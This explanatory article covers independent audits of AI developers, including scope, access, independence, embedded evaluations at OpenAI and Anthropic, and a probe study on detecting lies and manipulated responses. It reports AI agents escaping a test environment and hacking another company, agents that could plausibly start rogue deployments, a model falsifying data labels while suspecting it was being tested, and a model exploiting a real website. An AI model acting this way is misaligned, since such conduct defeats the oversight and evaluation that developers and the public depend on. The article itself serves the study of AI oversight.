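# Independent audits of AI systems and companies: how they are designed and what they find

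## What an independent audit is

In an independent audit of an AI system, an outside party compares evidence about the system with stated criteria and reports a conclusion to someone who relies on it. The auditor may look at a single product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, or at the whole company behind it. The practice comes from finance, where accountants inspect a company's books and publish an opinion because investors can't inspect the books themselves. AI poses a similar problem because the developers of the most capable general-purpose models (frontier AI) hold most of the evidence about whether those models are safe and keep much of it confidential.

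Outside examination of AI developers was informal until recently. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to stronger outside assessment. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external "auditors or evaluators". The two roles differ, since an evaluator can do useful work that is not an audit.

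### The parts of an audit

An audit needs an auditor and an auditee, the company or public body whose system or conduct is being examined. It also needs criteria for passing, which can come from a law, a technical standard or the auditee's own published claims. Without criteria, an auditor can describe a system but has no grounds for finding that it fails. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and reaches a conclusion. Someone outside must then use that conclusion, for example to decide whether to buy the product or insure the company, because otherwise the work is only private advice.

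*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, uses compatible definitions. "Verification" means confirming whether a specific claim is true, "evaluation" means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or organisation, and "assessment" means anything that involves either. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment by a qualified party, meant to give assurance that information is accurate or that a company meets the applicable standards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance.

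Assessments are usually classed as first-, second- or third-party, depending on who does them. In a first-party assessment, a company examines itself, as when a developer tests its own model before release. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a stake in the deal, typically a customer who sends engineers to check a supplier. A third-party assessment is done by someone who has, or should have, no stake in the result.

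Independent audits are one kind of third-party work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by an industry body of AI developers, lists three things that outsiders do for its members. They confirm that the developer ran its own tests properly, test the developer's safety claims by different methods, and supply expertise or extra hands that the developer lacks. The paper expressly leaves auditing and regulatory compliance out of its scope, but confirming and retesting could each form part of an audit because both start from a claim. Supplying extra hands is closer to contracting.

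Audits also differ in what they examine. An auditor of a hiring tool might check whether it recommends women and men at similar rates. An auditor of the organisation checks whether the company tests each update before release, who can overrule a bad test result, and where complaints go. A tool can pass its audit even if the organisation is badly run, and a later update can then break it. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the organisation in frontier AI, partly because a model can do harm inside the company without reaching a customer, and an auditor who looks only at released products would miss that. They use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of testing one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

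### Near relatives

Several other activities resemble audits and often contribute to them. Some of the examples come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, because it has done many of these activities.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the main techniques, including question sets graded by a second model, studies of whether people do a task better with AI help than without, and "capture the flag" exercises, in which an AI agent has to find a hidden item in a target computer system. The result is a pass or a fail only if someone has set a threshold. In the long run, the institute wanted to define in advance which results would cross one.

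Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. METR's *Updates* page records that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A red team produces a list of failures, which can be very valuable. But a short list may mean either that the system is strong or that the red team is weak, and the exercise itself includes no standard for how few failures are acceptable.

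Certification is a yes-or-no decision about whether a product or management system meets a published standard. If it does, the certifier attests to that and issues a certificate, often based on an audit. The AI Security Institute, writing before February 2025, thought that the science was too new for evaluations to serve as certification and that they could not support confident assurance that a given system is safe.

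A regulator's inspector may do much the same things as an auditor, with the difference that the law lets the inspector in and the regulator can impose penalties afterwards. Most auditors get in by contract or by invitation. (Some laws oblige a company to arrange an audit, which is a mixture of the two.)

An investigation starts from a known event and works backwards to its causes, while an auditor usually doesn't know whether anything has gone wrong and has to decide where to look. In 2026, for example, METR investigated how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

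### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a company called Brackwell sells a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. New York City requires yearly bias audits of tools like this. Brackwell advertises that its tool "treats women and men alike". A hospital chain wants outside evidence of this before it buys, so Brackwell hires an auditor.

The engagement begins with a contract. It settles the fee, the deadline, who may read the report, and whether the auditor can still publish if Brackwell dislikes the result. The two sides also have to turn the advertisement into a criterion, because "alike" is too vague to fail. They choose a rule of thumb that US employment regulators use: the lower group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the higher group's, so

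(selection rate of women) / (selection rate of men) ≥ 0.8

whenever women have the lower rate.

The next step is to set the scope. The auditor will examine version 3.2 of the tool for differences by sex, using US applications from January to June. The audit will not cover age, race or disability. The contract covers all jobs together and, at the auditor's insistence, each large job category separately.

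Brackwell then gives the auditor access to the application records and the tool's recommendations, lets the auditor submit made-up applications, and makes two engineers available for interview. Brackwell built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, and the auditor doesn't get to see inside that model. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of a downstream company like Brackwell is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too.

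In testing, the tool recommended 1,056 of 4,800 women (22%) and 1,872 of 7,200 men (26%) across all jobs, a ratio of 0.85, which passes. Among applicants for warehouse supervisor, it recommended 60 of 600 women (10%) and 144 of 900 men (16%), a ratio of about 0.63, which fails. If the contract had covered only the results across all jobs, Brackwell would have had a clean audit.

The auditor sends Brackwell a draft. Brackwell replies that 100 of the 900 men's records are duplicates, 24 of them with a recommendation. This is correct, so the auditor recalculates. Now 120 of 800 men, or 15%, have a recommendation, and the ratio rises to 0.67, which still fails. Brackwell also asks the auditor to replace "fails" with "shows room for improvement", and the auditor declines. The correction stage is meant for factual corrections like the first request, but companies can abuse it by making requests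 like the second. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, without undue influence on the conclusions.

The final report sets out the scope, criterion, evidence, reasoning and conclusion, and recommends that Brackwell withdraw the tool for warehouse jobs until it has fixed the problem. The hospital chain can use the report to decide whether to buy the tool, and may still buy it because it hires few warehouse supervisors.

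In the follow-up, Brackwell retrains the tool and the auditor runs the same tests on version 3.3. The old conclusion, whether favorable or not, doesn't carry over to the new version. Brundage and colleagues think conclusions about frontier systems can become misleading within days or weeks, and that auditors should state the conditions under which a finding no longer applies.

### Whether METR has audited anything

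*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a short statement from 2024, says that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, the OpenAI and Anthropic models it had examined in 2023. METR's reasons closely match the parts of the definition above. The work was under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to report its findings to any reader outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform the decision to release. The evidence was also limited. According to OpenAI's own documentation, the evaluators could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version.

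The later evaluations were public, so outsiders could read them, but METR's staff were modest about them. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before publication, and Lucas Sato of METR described the report as "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) begins to resemble an audit. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low. METR graded that claim, and the narrower claims supporting it, on whether the information was adequate, whether the analysis was rigorous and whether METR agreed. It read an unredacted draft and an internal critique by Anthropic staff, asked written questions and interviewed key employees. It agreed that the risk was low but had reservations about some of the reasoning.

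The review also included a correction stage. An earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one lists 9 minor and 3 significant. The totals alone don't show whether Anthropic improved its report or persuaded the reviewer to drop issues. METR says that Anthropic fixed many of the problems and that some of the remaining issues are new, which makes it more likely that the report improved.

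The criteria are the weakest part here. Anthropic wrote the claims, and "very low" is hardly more testable than Brackwell's "alike". A later case is better because it has a stated criterion, Anthropic's early warning threshold for the danger that AI systems come to automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This conclusion was unwelcome, though it is weaker than a finding that the models had crossed it.

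For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw reasoning text. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR examined the companies rather than particular products. It found that their internal AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. The evidence and editorial freedom were much better than in 2023, but METR chose the question itself, and there was no standard for any company to pass or fail. METR calls the exercise a pilot risk assessment, which seems right, and says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

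Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks effort alone can't fill the gap in criteria. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that company claims about losing control of AI are far too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. She wants outsiders to carry out open-ended investigations that produce evidence, with standards to follow later. She is probably right about the order for this kind of risk. Her argument is much weaker for a hiring tool, where a ratio and a threshold already exist, and the early-warning case suggests that even frontier developers sometimes commit to something an outsider can dispute.

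Gyges (2026) makes a harsher objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a good reason not to call METR a regulator, but a weaker reason not to call it an auditor, because an accountant can't stop a company from trading either. An auditor's power comes from its report and what readers do with it. By late 2026, METR's best engagements had most of the parts of an audit: an outside examiner, a named auditee, non-public evidence and a published conclusion. They only occasionally had criteria, and their readers were the general public, with no one obliged to act on the results.

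### Who does this work in late 2026

Nonprofits do much of the visible evaluation of frontier models. METR is funded by donations and, according to its list of assessments, accepts no payment for them, though AI companies give it free use of their models. SecureBio, another evaluator, works with Anthropic. The main government institutes are the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

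Commercial firms with more money are entering the field. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting company would place evaluators inside Anthropic and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report. Accounting firms and product certifiers such as UL Solutions bring long experience of auditing other things. It is not yet settled who will do the work. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies, and that Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models.

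Academics and journalists mostly conduct audits uninvited, using public products and whatever records they can get. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica obtained the risk scores that a program called COMPAS had given to thousands of people arrested in one Florida county, and checked them against records of who was later charged with new crimes.

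## Scope and access: what the auditor examines and may see

Every audit is limited by its scope, meaning the systems, practices, risks and dates it covers, and by access, meaning the evidence the auditor may use. For example, the reporters who examined COMPAS did not have the formula behind its scores, so they could count the program's mistakes but could not explain them.

A company can allow an audit a broad scope but little access, or the reverse. An auditor with complete access to a single model has a narrow scope but can still reach a solid conclusion about that model. An auditor who has to judge a whole company from its public chatbot has a very broad scope and almost no access. This second arrangement is more dangerous for readers because the conclusion will seem to cover much more than the evidence supports.

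### Choosing the scope

The most basic choice is whether to examine a single model or the company around it. Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for "scheming" (covertly working against their developers), thinks this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises three concerns. A model can do harm while the company is using it internally, which also concerns Brundage and colleagues. The company's procedures matter too, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Finally, a model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Better access to the released model would not have helped, because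 the incident fell outside the scope of such tests.

Someone also has to decide whether "the model" includes the setup around it, which OpenAI calls the "harness". The harness affects how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A model that fails a hacking exercise in a bare chat window might succeed with a good harness, so an auditor who tests only the chat window may be testing a weaker system than the one people will use.

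An audit's scope also depends on its criteria. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This gives them something definite to test, but the company chooses what to claim, and the audit doesn't cover risks about which it has claimed nothing. An outside standard can cover subjects the company avoids, though its drafters leave things out too. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives the example of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The law requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly, focusing on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The duty to report did not apply to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment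 and broke into another company's systems.

METR's investigation of that incident, the only external one according to Goyal and colleagues, had a very narrow scope. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report. Even if all the answers are right, the investigation did not cover anything outside those questions.

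### How a narrow conclusion comes to sound broad

Suppose Brackwell, the invented maker of hiring software, had limited the audit contract to results for all jobs combined. The auditor would have correctly reported that version 3.2 met the four-fifths rule for women and men on US applications from January to June. Brackwell might shorten this on its website to "passed an independent bias audit", and a manager at the hospital chain might remember only that the tool is unbiased. Nobody has made up a fact, but the manager now believes the tool is unbiased for older applicants, disabled applicants and warehouse supervisors. The auditor never examined whether that was true for any of these groups, and for warehouse supervisors it is false.

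Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra, an OpenAI model, over three days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra also stated that it might be in an evaluation, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Given this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

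Comparisons are also easy to misread. In July 2026 Apollo Research reported no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than its baseline models. That result is equally compatible with Sol and the baselines all being risky, though a casual reader could take it for a finding of low risk. Sol's 36% in the later test doesn't contradict the July conclusion, because falsifying labels is not catastrophic scheming, but most people who had read that conclusion probably wouldn't have expected it.

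OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state which claim a test was designed to support. Putting that claim in the headline would help even more, since the headline is the part people repeat.

### Kinds of access

Suppose a developer claims its new model lacks the skill to break into a well-defended network, and the model does badly on a hacking test. How much the auditor should believe the claim depends on what else the developer will let the auditor see.

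With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, as a customer does. A single successful break-in is enough to prove that a fault exists, and the auditor can also measure how often the model does something on a given set of inputs. Repeated failures by the model are harder to interpret, because it may lack the skill, need a better prompt, or be holding back. Some developers also share the probabilities that the model assigned to possible words, which is often called grey-box access. Some share the raw chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working through a problem, which might include a remark that the problem could be a test. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of them.

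White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. With the weights, the auditor can fine-tune the model on hacking exercises. If a little training raises the score sharply, the model probably had the skill all along, which is hard to establish from outputs alone. The auditor can also check the activations for signs that the model has recognised a test, and can search for inputs that defeat its safeguards much more efficiently than by trial and error. But the weights contain no record of what the company has done with the model.

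To judge whether a model's test results are reliable, the auditor needs documents, training data and logs. Internal results might show that an earlier version did much better on a hacking test than the current one. The training data might contain the test's answers, which would make even a good score meaningless. Logs of internal use are valuable because they come from real work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Documents are weaker evidence because the company's staff wrote them and usually choose which ones to hand over.

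Interviews reveal what nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention that the hacking test kept crashing, or that a colleague ran a better one in March. "They help you find your blind spots," says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An interview alone rarely proves much, since people misremember and may worry about their jobs, but it can help the auditor decide which document to ask for next.

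### The case against black-box audits, and what followed

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). At the time, outsiders examined leading models mostly by querying them, as METR had done in 2023. Casper and colleagues argued that querying tells auditors little about why a model fails, while white-box access lets them mount stronger attacks, study the model's workings more closely and fine-tune it. They used the term "outside-the-box" for access to code, documentation, data and internal findings, which help an auditor decide what to test. They also discussed technical, physical and legal safeguards that would allow auditors such access at little risk to security. They wanted auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret a result without knowing this.

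Goyal and colleagues report that some researchers treat black-box access as a necessary minimum, while others think the right level depends on the question being investigated. Charnock and colleagues (2026) argue that access should also include training data, safety information and the time allowed. Staufer and colleagues (2025) proposed "audit cards", a standard record of how an evaluation was done, including the auditor's access. Experimental evidence on whether more access helps is somewhat mixed. In one auditing game, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective that a team with only query access missed, but in another study, white-box detectors of deception only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

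Evaluators have gained more access to unreleased models, raw chains of thought and internal documents than to model internals. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to admit four outside groups, of which Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the only one whose announced work centres on internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the main audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, although Goodfire will publish some findings.

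### Whether data and computing power can replace access

An auditor can also be limited by data (here, the number of queries) and computing power. If a company won't give access to its model, the auditor might be able to compensate by asking more questions or analysing the answers more thoroughly. Goyal and colleagues tested this using small neural networks, or "probes", as artificial auditors. Each probe took in the information available to the auditor and produced a verdict.

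They varied the auditor's access, data and computing power. Access ranged from the model's final answer, to its numerical confidence, to its hidden layers, which are the stages of computation between input and output. Data was the number of queries, and computing power was the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices and looked for combinations that gave equally good audits. If an audit with plenty of data and little access does as well as one with little data and plenty of access, an auditor can trade one for the other.

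The probes had three jobs. In the fairness audit, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with only five inputs, on synthetic data and allowed the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

The manipulation audit assumed a dishonest developer. When the auditor sends an input, the developer secretly runs the model on a similar input that gets the opposite answer, and returns that answer. Brackwell could cheat this way by swapping in a near-identical applicant whom its tool rates more favorably. The probe had to distinguish honest responses from swapped ones across 1,500 small classifiers.

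The lie audit used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and had to classify whether the reply was a lie.

For manipulation and lies, the score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

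| Audit | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Cuts the average error by 0.01–0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04–0.10, if the probe is fairly large | Cuts the error by 0.02–0.10 |
| Manipulation | Raises the score from 0.50 by about 0.19 in all | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | The first hidden layer adds 0.13, and each deeper one 0.01 or less | From 100 to 3,000 transcripts: adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | 25 times larger: adds at most 0.035 |

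The fairness result makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of outputs, so an auditor can calculate it from outputs alone. More queries make the averages more accurate. Brackwell's corrected gap for warehouse supervisors was 0.05, and an auditor looking for a gap of that size would gain far more from extra data than from seeing inside the model.

In the manipulation audit, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50 regardless of data or computing power, because such an answer contains no information about the input that produced it. Access to confidence scores added 0.08, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and access to the one nearest the input added 0.05.

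For lies, auditors could trade data for access, but at a bad rate. Without hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts gave a score of 0.90. With one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave 0.92. Thirty times as much data therefore didn't quite make up for a single layer, on average, and the auditor who had both scored 0.98. (The Mistral model was an exception, where more data could make up for missing layers.)

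Goyal and colleagues say in their abstract that the three resources "can be fungible". That is true, but a company could easily read too much into it and offer more queries in place of access. That offer would be reasonable for a fairness audit, but if the auditor sees only final answers, extra queries would be useless against a developer who swaps inputs. The lie results do suggest an easy compromise, in which a company shares the activations of one layer and keeps the weights to itself. This would work only if the company were honest. To catch a dishonest company, the auditor would want several layers, because faking many layers consistently is harder than changing an answer.

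More worryingly, the probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and all the data, they scored 0.99 on the kind they had trained on but averaged only 0.67 on others. For two of the models, the probes did no better than guessing when the model, under pressure, chose a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. Training on more transcripts usually made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probe learned the peculiarities of the old ones. An auditor of a frontier model is mostly looking for dishonesty that nobody has labelled in advance, so 0.67 may be closer than 0.98 to how probes would perform in a real audit.

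Two of the study's three tasks use tiny classifiers, and the study tests access only to hidden layers, not to weights, training data, documents or staff. Other methods might also do better with the same resources. The results therefore can't show how much access an audit of frontier AI needs, but they do make it hard to defend one level of access for every kind of audit.

### METR's assessment of four companies

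METR's pilot in early 2026 had wide access to each company's models and information but covered only one risk. The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR combined this with its own tests of public models, a red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic and published literature.

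METR then organised the evidence around whether internal AI agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, whether they might have a motive to try, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. It judged that the agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment but lacked the means for a highly robust one. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose before it wrote the public report. It tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

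METR examined only misalignment risk from AI agents working inside the four developers. It excluded criminal misuse of public products, discrimination, and harm to users. It also excluded everything after mid-March, which matters because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so its public conclusion covers the four as a group, and readers can't tell whose safeguards were weakest.

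Any company in the pilot could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information, which makes even the list of participants hard to interpret. All four named companies stayed, to their credit, but a reader could not have known about a fifth that joined and then left. METR itself disclosed this option and thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must share. The option may well have been needed to get four competitors to take part in a first attempt. It would be a bad feature of a permanent system, because the companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to use it.

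### Why companies limit access

Security is the strongest reason to limit auditors' access. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and even query access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite researchers who have used it to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data, train imitations and get around its safeguards. Outside tests can also go wrong by accident. OpenAI describes a third-party hacking exercise in which a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model exploited the real website.

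Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets and personal data, and staff messages and usage logs contain a lot of both. Audits take up staff time too, though people mention this less. METR thanked employees at all four companies for the substantial effort they put into a process that had no template.

The usual answer to security concerns is to have auditors examine the evidence on the company's premises. Staff of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, are due to work at OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices, which makes it much harder for sensitive material to leave. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) examines cryptographic and hardware methods for protecting both sides' confidential information. Evaluators need to keep their test questions private because a company that sees the questions could train its model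 on them.

These replies address the risk of theft fairly well. They are weaker on trade secrets when the auditor has to read the secret to do the job, so the company must then rely on confidentiality agreements and redactions. They don't save staff time, and an auditor working on site probably takes up more of it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a good example of negotiated partial access. For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and see their raw chains of thought. They may also read selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can't publish results about internal-only models. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides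 whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. More agreements should include this kind of disclosure, since it reveals very little about the company's technology and lets readers know what the auditor could not examine.

### What OpenAI promised Apollo

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the access that employees have. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

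Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would work inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access". Their subject was subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it. They were to assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out;
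- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI would provide "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" (versions saved partway through training) for the first stage. It would also provide relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, explanations from researchers, and computing power.

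Critics objected immediately that this was not what Altman had promised. Apollo's staff could talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI had approved in advance, and Von Arx told NPR that none of the four groups could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo also couldn't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use.

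The argument sharpened in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks were continuing. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, arguing that the access fell short of the November announcement and was insufficient for the claims in Apollo's assessment. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's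 terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

The critics are clearly right that OpenAI has not so far given evaluators employee-like access. It is harder to say whether OpenAI has gone back on its November announcement. The word "selected" gave OpenAI a lot of discretion, and Chen's word "initial" suggests that more access might follow. But in the announcement OpenAI referred to models in the plural, even for the first stage, and did not mention limiting access to one part of one model's training. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI is offering less than it announced. Chen disputes that description, and the two sides were still negotiating in early December.

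A narrow scope isn't improper in itself. For its first assessment in the same programme, METR agreed to study a single run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), the largest that OpenAI had done, and it sets its own priorities within that run. Apollo's access, however, is too narrow for the claims it is meant to assess. With access to one part of one model's training, Apollo might be able to conclude that this part did not reward subversion, but it could hardly conclude anything about whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. Unless the claims change or the access grows, Apollo's most useful finding may be that it couldn't assess most of the claims, which the agreement allows it to say.

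### Risks that outsiders seldom examine

All of these engagements concern similar dangers. OpenAI lists outside assessments of GPT-5 that covered long-running autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. The embedded assessments of late 2026 focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. These priorities are reasonable for anyone worried about catastrophe, but most people who have a complaint about AI are concerned about something else.

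In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined how more than 180 release reports from developers, and about as many evaluations published after release, covered subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Outside evaluators did considerably better on bias, harmful content and uneven performance between groups, all of which they can study from a model's outputs.

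Outside evaluators did badly on questions that a system's outputs can't answer, such as how much electricity a training run used, where the training data came from, or what the company paid the people who screened it for violent material. Only the developer has those records. Developers told Reuel and colleagues in interviews that they often give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators want them.

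## Independence: who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

An auditor with a broad scope and full access may still write a lenient report if an honest one would mean losing money, future work or friends. Auditors are independent to the extent that the auditee can't put this kind of pressure on them. Their independence depends mainly on who selects them, who pays them, who can dismiss them, and what personal or career ties they have to the auditee.

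Letting a company choose its auditor can weaken independence even if nobody is corrupt. If the company can pick from ten auditors, it will probably prefer one whose past reports were mild, and the other nine will notice that mild reports help win work. Payment threatens independence most when the fee depends on the result or when the auditor hopes to be hired again next year. The power to dismiss the auditor can influence a report even if it is never used. An auditor's other ties to the company can also matter, including shares, friendships, past jobs and the hope of a future one.

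An auditor can easily meet some of these conditions and fail others. Suppose the hospital chain chooses and pays Brackwell's auditor, but the auditor used to work at Brackwell and would like to go back. Those ties could still bias the audit. If the city draws the auditor's name at random but lets Brackwell negotiate the fee, Brackwell can't choose a lenient auditor, but it can offer the one drawn extra money for a quick, easy audit. And if a charity pays for auditors with no ties to Brackwell, Brackwell might still cancel their access on the day they ask about warehouse supervisors.

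The maker of COMPAS did not choose or pay the ProPublica reporters who examined its risk scores, and it could not dismiss them. But the reporters never saw the formula behind the scores. Companies tend to give the best access to people they have chosen, so it is hard for an auditor to have both good access and full independence.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the economists ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. The experiment measured what happens when firms lose control over who audits them and what the auditor earns.

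Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strip auditors of their certification for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Even so, the regulator, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

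The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
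- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated an error for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

They then averaged the water errors and the air errors separately, and took the mean of those two averages. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

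Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where nobody had told the auditors to expect a check. The auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% were in the repeat readings, so about 29% of readings were false reports of compliance. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings.

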